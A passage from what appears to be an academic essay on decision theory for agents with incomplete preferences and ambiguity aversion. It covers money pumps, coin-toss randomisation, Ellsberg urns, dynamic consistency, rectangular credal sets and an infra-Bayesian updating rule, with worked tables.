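Each box gives the agent an even chance of A or B, and the right one adds a dollar. Under every completion, the average utility of A and B is higher with the dollar than without it. Prospectism therefore requires the agent to take the right box. Yet if the agent could look inside, it would have no preference between the boxes, whichever way the coin had landed. Hare leans towards prospectism but also describes a rival theory, deferentialism, which lets the agent defer to its better-informed self and take either box.

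Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that the agent may take the left box. They propose a principle called Competitiveness, under which an agent may choose an option if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than those of the alternatives. The left box meets this condition in both columns of the table.

Hare argued that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and that the agent knows of no reason to take the left one. Bales and colleagues reply that counting reasons item by item can lead an agent to the wrong choice. In their counterexample, one box holds a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and a coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box. The right box also holds a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher is in the left box and both boxes also contain a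 suit. The agent wants a suit together with casual clothes far more than anything else on offer, so it should take the left box, the only one that can provide both. Counting item by item favors the right box, because the two boxes give the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right one has the dollar. This is a good objection to Hare's argument but not to prospectism, which compares whole outcomes and can also recommend the left box in this case.

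*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends taking Hare's right box. Without its dollar, the right box would offer the same even chance of A or B as the left box, but with the coin results exchanged. If the agent is indifferent between these two gambles, it must prefer the right box with the dollar to the left box, because the dollar makes the right box better however the coin lands.

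Bales and colleagues would have to deny that the agent must be indifferent. Francis and Gustafsson argue for indifference by bringing in a third outcome, poison, that is worse than A and B in every respect. Surely the agent does not care whether it gets A on heads and poison on tails or the other way round, and the same goes for B and poison. Now take four gambles over three equally likely states:

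| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | B | A |
| G3 | B | Poison | A |
| G4 | B | A | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping poison with A or with B, so the agent should be indifferent between adjacent gambles and, by transitivity, between G1 and G4. Both G1 and G4 give poison in state 3, so by the sure-thing principle the agent can ignore that state. The two gambles then differ only in which of two equally likely states gives A and which gives B. Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle, but someone who makes them could still accept this argument, because every chance here is known.

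An agent whose preferences come from unanimity over pairs of probabilities and utilities prefers the right box, because it is better under every pair. Competitiveness therefore challenges both prospectism and the use of unanimity for gambles over incomparable outcomes.

### The weak money pump and a vote among completions

Prospectism can exclude the left box because every completion ranks the boxes the same way. It has more trouble with a series of choices on which completions disagree. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, sets out Peterson's pump in three steps. The agent first swaps A+, a slightly better version of A, for B, and then swaps B for A, relying on a different completion each time. These two steps are the same as in the single-souring pump. The agent then pays a small sum to swap A for A+, which it prefers, and so ends up with its original option and less money.

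In the urn example, A+ pays 18 if the ball is green, B pays 15 if it is red, and A pays 15 if it is green. Peterson calls the pump weak because the agent's preferences require only the last swap. No single completion supports both of the first two swaps, so an agent that chose one completion and kept it would be safe from the pump, but prospectism does not require this.

Kaivanto's remedy is to let all the completions vote. If the agent knows only that A+ is better than A, and sets ties aside, there are three possible rankings, which differ only in whether B comes first, second or last. In a Borda count, each ranking gives two points to its first option, one to its second and none to its last:

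| Option | Points if B is first | Points if B is second | Points if B is last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent now ranks A+ first, B second and A third, so it refuses the first swap. Other voting methods would also work, but Kaivanto requires the agent to use the same method throughout a series of choices and to avoid methods that use chance, even to break ties.

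The agent must also keep to one list of options. Suppose there are gaps between every version of A and every version of B. If the list contains A, B and an improved B+, the same count gives A three points and B one, which reverses their order in the table. A trader could therefore exploit an agent that held a new vote for each offer. When the list is A+, B and a worsened B−, the agent swaps A+ for B. When the list changes to A, B and B+, it swaps B for A, so it has gone from A+ to A. The vote protects the agent only if it fixes the list in advance, much as an agent that adopts one member has to keep to that member.

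Kaivanto also claims that ranking A+ above B gives the agent a better-than-even chance of getting the option with the higher utility. The idea comes from a game in which a player sees one of two unknown numbers and must guess whether it is the larger. A player who draws a random threshold, and says "larger" whenever the number is above it, will be right more than half the time. Kaivanto uses A as the threshold. If B turns out to be worth less than A, A+ is certainly the better choice. This reasoning applies to an agent that has a complete ranking but cannot identify it. If the ranking has a genuine gap, A+ and B have no hidden utilities for the agent to guess.

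### One toss or many

Deciding by chance can make the agent vulnerable to the money pump again, even when the coin is fair. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at each offer in the urn chain and swaps on heads. It keeps 18 on green with probability 1/2, stops at 15 on red with probability 1/4, and ends with 15 on green, the loss it wanted to avoid, with probability 1/4.

The agent can instead toss a coin once to choose between plans. It has three: keep 18 on green, swap once and end up with 15 on red, or swap twice and end up with 15 on green. Swapping twice is worse than keeping 18 on green under both members of the credal set, so the agent discards that plan and tosses between the other two. Tossing once between the two members and adopting the one the coin selects leads to the same two possible outcomes here, so neither method leaves the agent with 15 on green.

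These figures show what the repeated tosses cost:

| Procedure | Green-heavy member | Blue-heavy member |
|---|---|---|
| A fair toss at each offer | 6.92 | 4.08 |
| One fair toss between plans | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| One toss, keeping 18 on green with probability 3/4 | 7.25 | 4.25 |

One fair toss is not better than repeated tosses under both probabilities in the agent's set, because it leaves the agent with a bet on green less often. The weighted toss is better under both, because it gives the agent a bet that pays 18 on green whenever the repeated tosses would give one that pays 15 on green, and is otherwise the same.

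A single toss lets the agent avoid favouring one member without a reason, but it helps only if the agent abides by the result. Suppose the coin selects the plan of swapping once. The result gives the agent no information about the urn, so when the second offer arrives, 15 on red and 15 on green are still incomparable, and the agent's preferences allow it to toss again.

### When a toss is better than either bet

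An agent that follows the worst-case rule can strictly prefer tossing a coin between two bets to taking either one. The bets of 18 on green and 18 on blue are each worth 4 at worst. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide between them, its chance of winning is half the probability of green plus half the probability of blue. Those probabilities add up to 2/3 whatever the urn contains, so the chance is always 1/3. The toss is therefore worth 6 under both members, which is more than either bet is worth at worst.

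The toss works as a hedge because each bet does well where the other does badly. If the prize on blue is only 12, the best mixture takes the green bet with probability 2/5 and is worth 4.8 under both members, whereas the green bet alone is worth 4 at worst. A toss between 15 on red and 18 on green does not hedge in this way. It is worth 6.5 under the green-heavy member but 4.5 under the blue-heavy one, while the bet on red alone is worth 5 under both.

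This difference helps to interpret experiments in which people choose to randomise. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) tested for incomplete preferences and for a preference for randomising. About half of the participants in the first experiment made choices that do not fit any model combining complete preferences with certainty independence. Certainty independence means that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, does not change which one a person prefers. The worst-case rule satisfies this condition. Under any such model, the value of a coin toss between a bet with known chances and one with unknown chances lies between the values of the two bets, so the toss can be as good as the better bet only when they tie.

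In an earlier version of the paper, Cettolin and Riedl reported that about half of their subjects behaved as if they had incomplete preferences arising from several probability functions. Mistakes, distorted perceptions of probability and a wish to avoid regret did not explain the pattern. It persisted when the experimenters varied the prize on the ambiguous option. The result is good evidence against the simplest models of complete preferences, but people with complete preferences that violate certainty independence might also want to randomise.

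In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) addressed this problem by identifying which choices broad classes of complete preferences could produce. Choices outside that set reveal an inability to rank the options. When their subjects' choices did not fit expected utility, flexible models of complete preferences often could not explain them either. Halevy and colleagues trace deliberate randomising to three sources: indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. In the urn example, someone might toss a coin between 15 on red and a sure 5 because the two are equally good, between green and blue as a hedge, and between 15 on red and 18 on green because they cannot rank the two. A coin toss alone therefore does not show that a person's preferences are incomplete.

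### Why the agent may toss again

The worst-case rule recommends the toss between green and blue, but it may then recommend against accepting the outcome. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent gets the bet that pays 18 on green. This bet is worth 4 at worst, while another toss would be worth 6. The agent would therefore pay 1 for a new toss, which leaves it with 5 at worst. After that toss, the agent again holds a bet on a single colour and has the same reason to pay. An agent that looks only one toss ahead could repeat this until it ran out of money.

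The economist Mark Machina describes a mother who behaves more sensibly. As *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* retells it, she has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child without a toss, but once the coin has landed she would rather give it to the winner than toss again. Expected utility theory cannot explain this if the only outcomes are "the first child gets the treat" and "the second child gets the treat", because a toss between them can never be better than both. The theory can explain it if the outcomes also include whether each child had a fair chance. The toss makes the distribution fair, and it remains fair after the coin has landed.

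One reader of the essay objected that the mother values fairness, which standard decision theory can accommodate. That is true of her, but the agent with the urn cares only about its prizes, and a bet on green pays the same whether or not it came from a toss. To stop after one toss, the agent has to treat the hedge as still in force. In the essay, it does this by using a "virtual interval", a correction carried forward from earlier bets. Two agents with identical bets on green may therefore choose differently. The one whose bet came from a coin toss keeps it, while the one that received it outright would rather toss.

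## Can it judge by the worst case and remember its earlier bets?

*The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* uses the virtual interval as part of a method for betting with imprecise probabilities. An agent using this method judges everything it holds by the worst case, and carries a correction forward whenever it learns something. The author claims that such an agent makes both Ellsberg choices and that nobody can money-pump it. But Elga and Gustafsson argue that ambiguity-averse agents are open to money pumps under general conditions. The method is a simple case of variational preferences, a family of models in economics that includes the worst-case rule.

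### Probabilities as ordered pairs

The author replaces each exact probability with an "oriented interval", which is an ordered pair of numbers. In the urn, green has a probability of 1/3 ± 1/9, or (4/9, 2/9), and blue has a probability of 1/3 ∓ 1/9, or (2/9, 4/9). Both intervals run from 2/9 to 4/9, but because the signs are reversed, one colour is at the top of its interval when the other is at the bottom, so the two always add up to 2/3.

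The first number in each pair is the probability under the green-heavy member of the credal set, and the second is that under the blue-heavy member. Oriented intervals are thus a compact way to write a credal set with two members. The author notes that triples or longer lists would work too, which amounts to adding members. Neither number in a pair may be 0 or 1 unless both are, so that if one member can update on an event, the other can too.

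In a comment below the essay, the author calls one event "unambiguously more likely" than another if their intervals do not overlap, or if they overlap but have the same orientation and neither contains the other. Apart from ties, this is the same as unanimity. Suppose one pair is higher than another in both places. If the two have the same orientation, the first has both the higher top and the higher bottom, so neither contains the other. If they have opposite orientations, the lower number of the first pair exceeds the higher number of the second, so they cannot overlap. Conversely, in both of the author's cases, one pair is higher in both places.

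The method therefore starts from the same gaps as before. The agent chooses between incomparable options by the worst-case rule, taking the one whose interval has the largest minimum. The interval need not cover every possible makeup of the urn, which might contain no green balls. The author treats 1/2 ± 1/2 as extreme ambiguity aversion, and a narrower interval as a compromise between judging by the worst case and judging by the average. The interval's width reflects both the agent's ignorance and its aversion to ambiguity.

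### Prices and boots

The worst-case rule explains the author's prices for tickets that pay 9. The green ticket is worth (4, 2). If an agent with no other bets buys it at price x, it ends up with (4 − x, 2 − x). The worst case is 2 − x, so it will pay at most 2. If it sells the ticket instead, it ends up with (x − 4, x − 2), so it asks at least 4.

| Ticket paying 9 | Value under the two members | Buys for at most | Sells for at least |
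|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Green | (4, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| Blue | (2, 4) | 2 | 4 |
| Red or blue | (5, 7) | 5 | 7 |
| Green or blue | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |

These prices change once the agent has open bets, because it applies the rule to its total holdings. If it already has the green ticket, its worst case is 2. It will now pay up to 4 for the blue ticket, since the two tickets together are worth 6 under either member, and paying 4 leaves it with 2, the same as its current worst case. It will also sell the green ticket for as little as 2. Once it holds both tickets, the value of its holdings no longer depends on the member, and it goes back to the prices in the table. The prices depend only on the length and orientation of the interval, so an agent with holdings worth (104, 102) would quote the same prices as one with (4, 2).

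The author compares this to trading in boots. Someone who values a pair at $30 might pay only $10 for a single left boot, but want $20 to sell one from a pair. If they already had an odd left boot, they would pay $20 for a matching right boot. A bet on red is like a pair, a bet on green is like two left boots and a bet on blue is like two right boots. Preferring red to green is then like preferring a pair to two left boots, and preferring "green or blue" to "red or blue" is like preferring two pairs to one left boot and three right ones. Both preferences are sensible, and nobody can exploit a person for having them.

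As long as the agent learns nothing new, the method also protects it from the chain of swaps. The agent accepts a swap only if the worst case of its total holdings does not fall. Holdings that are worse than its starting ones under both members have a lower worst case, so no series of accepted swaps can lead to them. In the urn chain, the agent trades 18 on green, worth 4 at worst, for 15 on red, worth 5 at worst. It then refuses to swap that for 15 on green, worth 3.33 at worst.

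The analogy fails when the agent learns something about the urn. A boot matches its partner whatever the owner learns, but if the agent holds tickets on green and blue and learns that the ball is not blue, the blue ticket becomes worthless and no longer balances the green one.

### Learning that the ball is not blue

This is how the agent in the earlier example came to plan a bet on green and then switch to red. With a prize of 1, the value of a bet is the probability of winning it. If the ball is not blue, the agent will choose between red and green. If the ball is blue, the agent wins the prize in one version of the problem and nothing in the other.

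| Choice | Beforehand, if blue wins | Beforehand, if blue loses | After learning "not blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | (2/3, 2/3) | (4/9, 2/9) | (4/7, 2/5) |
| Red | (5/9, 7/9) | (1/3, 1/3) | (3/7, 3/5) |

If blue is a winning colour, green has the better worst case before the news, but red has the better worst case after the agent updates each member separately. Before the news, the blue-heavy member's low probability for green was offset by its high probability for blue. The news rules out blue, so the low probability for green now lowers green's worst case.

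Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, describe the same reversal using an urn with different colours, and show that changing the updating rule alone cannot solve the problem. The agent plans to choose red if blue loses and green if blue wins. Once it knows that the ball is not blue, the remaining choice is identical in the two versions. An agent that considers only this remaining choice must choose the same way in both, so it must abandon one of the two plans. Credal sets with a special structure, called rectangular sets, avoid the reversal, but an agent with such a set would not make both plans. To carry out both Ellsberg plans, the agent has to remember whether it had a bet on blue.

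### Carrying a correction forward

The virtual interval stores this memory. When the agent learns something, the value of its open bets may change, and the midpoint of the interval moves with it. The method keeps the interval's length and orientation fixed by adding a correction that cancels any change in them. The agent then adds the same correction to every option it considers.

If blue wins, the agent's plan was worth (2/3, 2/3), an interval of zero length. After the news, its bet on green is worth (4/7, 2/5), or about (0.571, 0.400). The correction is therefore about (−0.086, +0.086), which brings the length back to zero. With this correction, keeping green counts as 0.486 under both members, and switching to red counts as (0.343, 0.686). The agent keeps green because its worst case is 0.486, compared with 0.343 for red.

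If blue loses, the agent planned to choose red, which was worth (1/3, 1/3). The news changes this to (0.429, 0.600), so the correction has the opposite sign. After the correction, red counts as 0.514 under both members and green as 0.314 at worst, so the agent keeps red. It now carries out both Ellsberg plans, although the bets and the evidence in front of it are the same in the two versions.

The correction also explains why an agent that has tossed a coin between 18 on green and 18 on blue doesn't toss again. The toss was worth (6, 6). If the coin selects green, the bet is worth (8, 4) and the correction is (−2, +2). With the correction added, keeping the bet counts as 6, while a new toss counts as (4, 8), or 4 at worst. One reader asked whether the correction should disappear when the agent trades away the bet that produced it. The author replied that the correction belongs to the agent,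 not to any particular bet. If it disappeared, a new toss would also count as 6, and the agent would have no reason to prefer its current bet.

A method like this violates separability, because the agent's choice depends on what it could have won on a branch that is no longer possible. Another reader objected that such facts have nothing to do with the consequences of the choice. The author answers that the agent's probabilities settle some choices and leave others open, and that the memory matters only for the open ones. The memory cannot lead the agent to act against a unanimous preference, because the agent adds the same correction to every option, so an option that is better under both members remains better under both.

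### A test of dynamic consistency

The author also claims that the method is dynamically consistent. The following example tests this claim. An agent has holdings worth (0, 1). Someone will toss a fair coin unrelated to these holdings, and if it lands heads, the agent can accept a change worth (+0.2, −1.5).

Heads has a probability of 1/2 under both members, so before the toss, a plan to accept on heads adds half of the change to the agent's holdings. This plan is worth (0.1, 0.25), or 0.1 at worst. A plan to refuse is worth (0, 1), or 0 at worst, so the agent plans to accept.

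Suppose the coin lands heads. The agent learns nothing about its holdings, which are still worth (0, 1), so there is no change to correct. Accepting would give it (0.2, −0.5), with a worst case of −0.5, so it refuses, contrary to its plan. Under the second member, its holdings are worth 1, which was enough to cover half of the 1.5 loss when it made the plan but is not enough to cover the full loss it now faces.

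The agent can avoid this by counting the plan itself as an open bet. Its holdings before the toss are then worth (0.1, 0.25), with the second number higher by 0.15. After heads, they are worth (0.2, −0.5), and adding a correction of (−0.425, +0.425) restores the earlier difference. With this correction, accepting counts as (−0.225, −0.075) and refusing as (−0.425, 1.425). The agent accepts because the worst case is −0.225 if it accepts and −0.425 if it refuses.

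Counting the plan as an open bet works in general. Suppose the best plan is worth m at worst, and an alternative had no better worst case beforehand. Then some member valued the alternative at m or less. That member's margin is the amount by which it values the plan above m. The member's loss from departing from the plan was at least as large as this margin, even after being multiplied by the probability that the agent would ever face the choice. Once the agent faces the choice, the loss counts in full, so it is still at least as large as the margin. The correction preserves every member's margin, so the alternative still has no better worst case than the plan.

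On this reading, the author's claim is true under Hanany and Klibanoff's definition of dynamic consistency. They require only that the chosen plan remain best among the available options that would have paid the same if the event had not happened. But the agent can take into account only plans it has made. If the offer on heads comes as a surprise, the agent refuses a change it would have agreed to before the toss.

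### The exact rule

A more exact rule gives the agent the same answer whether or not it foresaw the offer. Suppose event E has happened, and the agent must choose among several options. For each member i, let p_i be the probability that it gave to E, and let v_i(f) be the expected utility of option f now that E has happened. Let k_i be the part of member i's original expected utility that came from the cases in which E did not happen. Before the news, a plan to choose f if E happened was worth p_i · v_i(f) + k_i under member i. To rank the options as it would have ranked them then, the agent should choose the option with the highest value of

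min over i of [ p_i · v_i(f) + k_i ].

In the urn example, the probability of "not blue" was 7/9 under the first member and 5/9 under the second. If blue also wins, the blue draws that did not happen add 2/9 and 4/9 to the value of each bet. Green is therefore worth 7/9 × 4/7 + 2/9 = 2/3 under the first member and 5/9 × 2/5 + 4/9 = 2/3 under the second. By the same calculation, red is worth 5/9 and 7/9, so the agent is back to its original comparison.

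The next table compares the worst cases under each procedure. Its first two columns are for the version of the urn problem in which blue wins, and the last two are for the coin. Values can be compared only within a row, because each procedure measures value from a different starting point.

| Procedure | Keep green | Switch to red | Accept on heads | Refuse on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update each member, with no memory | 0.400 | 0.429 | −0.5 | 0 |
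| Virtual interval, without counting the plan to accept | 0.486 | 0.343 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Virtual interval, counting the plan to accept | 0.486 | 0.343 | −0.225 | −0.425 |
| Exact rule | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.1 | 0 |

The virtual interval corrects for the missing branches, but it gives later gains and losses their full size instead of multiplying them by p_i. This makes it the more cautious of the two rules. Whenever the virtual interval favours giving up what the agent holds, the exact rule does too, by the argument about margins. The reverse is not true, as the surprise offer shows.

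An agent with a single probability function needs neither rule. Multiplying every option's value by the same p and adding the same k cannot change the options' order, so the agent can forget the missing branches. If the agent has two probability functions, p and k can differ between them, and this can change which function determines the worst case.

Hanany and Klibanoff attribute a rule of this form to Mark Machina and the economist David Schmeidler. After E, the agent compares f with h as it would earlier have compared two complete plans. One plan gives f if E happens and the other gives h, and both give the agent's actual choice if E does not happen. Under one of the updating rules in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), as Pires explains, the agent instead assumes that it would have received the best possible prize if E had not happened. In the urn example, it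 would then always reason as if blue won. It would keep only the member that gave "not blue" the higher probability, which is the green-heavy one, and so choose green. That matches its plan if blue does win, but if blue loses, its plan was to choose red. To keep both plans, the agent has to remember its actual bet.

### The same rule in infra-Bayesianism

The exact rule also appears in infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020 for agents that cannot assume their hypotheses include a true description of the world. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a simple statement of it and the first working implementation. Their agent replaces each member of the credal set with a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability function, λ is a scale factor and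 b is a number called the offset. The pair gives an option f the value

λ · E_μ(f) + b,

and the agent judges f by the lowest of these values.

When the agent observes E, it removes the cases outside E from each μ, but at first it does not scale up what remains. It adds the expected value of the removed cases to the offset. If blue wins, the agent has the following record after it learns that the ball is not blue:

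| Member | Weight on red | Weight on green | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-heavy | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Blue-heavy | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 |

A prize of 1 on green is worth 4/9 + 2/9 under the first member and 2/9 + 4/9 under the second, which is 2/3 either way. The same prize on red is worth 5/9 under the first and 7/9 under the second. The weights already include p_i, and the offsets are the k_i, so the update agrees with the exact rule. The agent then rescales the values so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1, which doesn't change the order of the options. Here it subtracts 2/9 and divides by 7/9, so green is worth 4/7 at worst and red 3/7.

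An agent could try to avoid offsets by choosing carefully which members to update. Hanany and Klibanoff develop rules that keep only members that let the chosen plan remain optimal. In the urn example, if blue wins, the agent could discard the blue-heavy member. On its own, the green-heavy member favours green by 4/7 to 3/7, so the agent keeps its plan.

Which members remain must depend on the other available options as well as on what the agent chose. Hanany and Klibanoff show this with an urn that contains 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. The agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow and can bet on black or red. It had planned to bet on black if yellow would have paid nothing, and on red if yellow would have paid the prize. With only those two options, it could keep both plans by retaining just the member that gives black and red equal chances. If it can also choose a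 hedge that pays 19/36 of the prize on either colour, it keeps to its plan only if every member it retains gives the planned colour a probability of at least 19/36. No member can do that for both colours, so the two plans require different members.

Hanany and Klibanoff prove that, even with this freedom, an agent that relies only on a set of updated probabilities cannot always preserve its whole earlier ranking of plans that agree outside E. The table of weights and offsets helps to explain why. Under a set of probabilities alone, a sure payoff has the same value for every member. With the offsets, a payoff of nothing after "not blue" is worth 2/9 under one member and 4/9 under the other, because they disagree about how much the bet on blue was worth. No set of probabilities on the remaining colours can represent this disagreement.

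### The subsidised trade

Several readers of *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* argued that the method makes agents miss out on gains even if nobody can exploit them. One imagined two agents who are alike except that one owns a bet worth exactly 1/2 and the other owns a bet worth 1/2 ± 1/4. A government offers each of them 0.1 if they swap. Agents who value both bets at 1/2 would swap and each be 0.1 better off. Ambiguity-averse agents would not, because the owner of the first bet would go from 0.5 to a worst case of 0.35. Yet a swap would still leave one agent with each bet, and both would have 0.1 more.

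The author replies that a similar argument would prove that a rock is worth at least $90. Suppose one person has $100, another has a rock, and each would receive $10 for swapping. If they refuse, they too pass up a subsidy, but nobody would conclude that they had undervalued the rock. The author then changes the original example, making the first bet worth 1/4 instead of 1/2. Now the ambiguity-averse agents swap, since each one's worst-case value rises from 0.25 to 0.35. An agent that values the uncertain bet at 1/2 refuses to give it up for 0.35, so by the critic's reasoning, this agent would be the one passing up money.

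This is a good reply to the claim that an agent loses by refusing the original swap, because the owner of the first bet would get something it likes less by swapping. But because the example is symmetric, refusing does leave the two agents worse off together. Suppose a fair coin will decide who gets which bet. Before the toss, each agent's prospects are worth (0.625, 0.375), and a binding agreement to swap would raise them to (0.725, 0.475). Both would sign it then, but if they wait until they know which bet they have, one of them will refuse.

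The same critic pointed out that an agent with exact probabilities can also make money as a dealer, because it can buy and sell bets at nearly the same price. An ambiguity-averse agent must leave a wide gap between its buying and selling prices, so it will lose customers to the agent with exact probabilities.

### Width, bookkeeping and correctness

Another objection is that the width of the interval is arbitrary. The critic said that a Bayesian has to make up one number for the probability of green, and this agent has to make up two. The width affects which bets the agent chooses. If someone removed red balls from the urn, the author would keep betting on red rather than green until fewer than 20 were left. An agent that gave green and blue equal probabilities would switch to green once fewer than 30 were left. An agent whose interval for green went down to zero would still bet on red if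 only one red ball were left.

The author concedes that Bayesians have principled ways to choose a prior in some cases, including this one, but also offers a rationale for the width of 1/9. A Bayesian who considers every mixture of green and blue equally likely bets roughly as if they had seen one ball of each colour. Of the author's two members, one bets as if it had seen two green balls and one blue, and the other as if it had seen one green and two blue. This suggests how the interval should narrow as the agent draws more balls, but the number of imaginary balls is still a choice. The agent also has to choose a starting virtual interval. Zero is the obvious choice, though the author accepts that any other would be just as consistent.

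The method also requires more bookkeeping, because the agent must track how each trade affects its total exposure. An agent with exact probabilities that cares only about expected value can consider unrelated trades separately. The author accepts that the method is more complex than ideal Bayesian reasoning, but notes that risk-averse Bayesians cannot fully separate their trades either. The work grows quickly with the number of unrelated uncertainties. If each of two urns could lean towards green or blue, the agent needs four members to cover the combinations, and for ten urns it needs 1,024.

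With offsets, the agent can forget its individual past bets and store only the weights and one offset for each member. Aryal and colleagues store even less by keeping only the corner points of the set, which is enough because the update is linear and creates no new corner points. But to calculate the offsets, the agent still has to know what it would have gained on the branches that did not happen, including the results of choices it would have made there. Aryal and colleagues' implementation handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes.

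Some readers objected that being consistent does not make the agent right. Suppose the urn has 31 red balls and 60 that are green or blue. The author still prefers to bet on "green or blue", which has a probability of 60/91, rather than "red or blue". If green and blue are equally likely, "red or blue" has a probability of 61/91, so the author gives up a 1/91 chance of winning the prize. The author answers that this calculation assumes the probabilities in dispute. A money pump argument does not need that assumption, because the agent loses by its own standards. The author therefore sees a gap between what money pumps can prove and the full Bayesian theory.

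When the true odds are known, one can measure what caution costs. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent a repeated choice between two levers, one of which paid out with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying lever occasionally cost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put no probability on being in a risky world and judged by the worst case. They measured each agent's regret, which is how far its expected reward fell short of the best policy for that world:

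| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 0.4 |

The Bayesians in the table always pulled the lever they expected to pay more. The cautious agent did far better than the Bayesian with a badly mistaken prior, but no better than those with accurate priors. In mostly risky worlds, it beat another Bayesian, not in the table, that had an accurate prior but chose partly at random to explore. That Bayesian's median regret was 28.8. In mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of the accurate Bayesian in the table.

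## Can a worst-case rule stay consistent without that memory?

The virtual interval keeps the agent to its plan by having it remember what it would have won if the ball had been blue. Economists have looked for other ways to deal with the switch from green to red after the news "not blue". As Galanis (2021) describes, expected-utility agents satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability, which economists usually call consequentialism, but ambiguity-sensitive agents must in general give up one of them. Some economists restrict the agent's beliefs until both hold. Others let the agent's plan affect how it updates, or accept the reversal and have the agent plan around it.

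### Enlarging the credal set

For someone betting on "green or blue", the worst combination is a high chance of "not blue" followed by a low chance of green. The green-heavy member gives the first and the blue-heavy member gives the second, but no member gives both.

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, avoid the reversal by requiring the credal set to include all such combinations. Suppose a signal will tell the agent whether E has happened. The set is rectangular if, for any members p, q and r, it also contains the probability function that gives each event A the probability

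p(E) · q(A | E) + p(not E) · r(A | not E).

The urn's credal set is not rectangular when the signal is "blue or not". Making it so adds the two middle rows of this table:

| Chance of "not blue" from | Chances after "not blue" from | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-heavy | Green-heavy | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Green-heavy | Blue-heavy | 7/15 | 14/45 | 2/9 |
| Blue-heavy | Green-heavy | 5/21 | 20/63 | 4/9 |
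| Blue-heavy | Blue-heavy | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 |

The chance of red, which the agent knows to be 1/3, now ranges from 5/21 to 7/15. With a prize of 1, the worst cases change as follows:

| Bet | Original set | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 5/21 (0.238) |
| Green | 2/9 | 2/9 (0.222) |
| Green or blue | 2/3 | 8/15 (0.533) |
| Red or blue | 5/9 | 5/9 (0.556) |

The agent now plans to bet on red whether or not blue also wins. After "not blue" it still prefers red, which is worth 3/7 at worst against 2/5 for green, so it keeps to its plan. But it prefers "red or blue" to "green or blue", so half of the Ellsberg pattern is lost. No other rectangular set would restore the pattern. With any rectangular set, the agent can value a plan by working backwards from the worst cases after the signal, so the colour that is better after "not blue" is also better beforehand, in both versions of the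 problem.

Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that follows the worst-case rule at every stage, and ignores outcomes that are no longer possible, is dynamically consistent exactly when its credal set is rectangular and it updates every member by conditional probability. They work through a similar urn, acknowledge the lost preference, and conclude that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings, though they think it is natural in others. Suppose a price rises or falls by 1 each day, and the agent thinks that the chance of a rise is between 40 and 60 per cent each day, whatever happened before. Its beliefs allow any combination of daily chances within that range, so its credal set is rectangular from the start.

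They also distinguish the probabilities an agent considers possible from the set it uses to choose. On their view, the enlarged set also reflects how the agent reasons backwards from later choices, so using it does not mean that the agent doubts the number of red balls. This answers the objection that the agent has a false belief, but its choices are still strange. It would pay at most 2.14 for a ticket paying 9 on red, although it knows that the chance of winning is 1/3. If no signal were due, it could use the original set and pay up to 3. The agent therefore values the ticket less when it expects to be told whether the ball is blue, even though it has no later decision to make about the ticket.

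Rectangularity also depends on what the agent will learn. If it will learn whether the ball is red, the original set is rectangular, because both members give red the same probability, but the enlarged set is not. An agent therefore has to know what it will learn, and in what order, before it can choose its credal set. It cannot avoid this by preparing for every possible signal. *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information* (Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos, 2017) cites a result by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton that an agent that is dynamically consistent for all possible flows of information must act as if it had a single probability for each event, which rules out any sensitivity to ambiguity.

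Complete ignorance is a special case, because a set that contains every probability function already contains every combination. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, studies this case with artificial agents in mind, since programs often solve decision trees by working backwards. The worst-case rule passes Giang's test of consistency, but a rule that averages the best and worst outcomes fails. For example, the averaging rule values a bet that pays 0 or 1 at 1/2. If a signal will either reveal that the bet pays 0 or leave both outcomes possible, the bet will then be worth 0 or 1/2, and averaging these values gives 1/4 instead. The worst-case rule values the bet at 0 with or without the signal. But it also values bets on red, green and blue at 0 each, so a completely ignorant agent has no reason to prefer known chances.

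### Can the agent keep to what it knows?

Riedel and colleagues separate the information an agent receives from the set of probabilities it selects in response. One might expect the agent to select only probabilities that fit the information. In the urn, this would leave it with a single probability function. Suppose it selects two functions that both give red a probability of 1/3 but give green probabilities of g and h. Rectangularity requires it to combine the first function's chance of "not blue" with the second's chances afterwards, and the combination gives red a probability of

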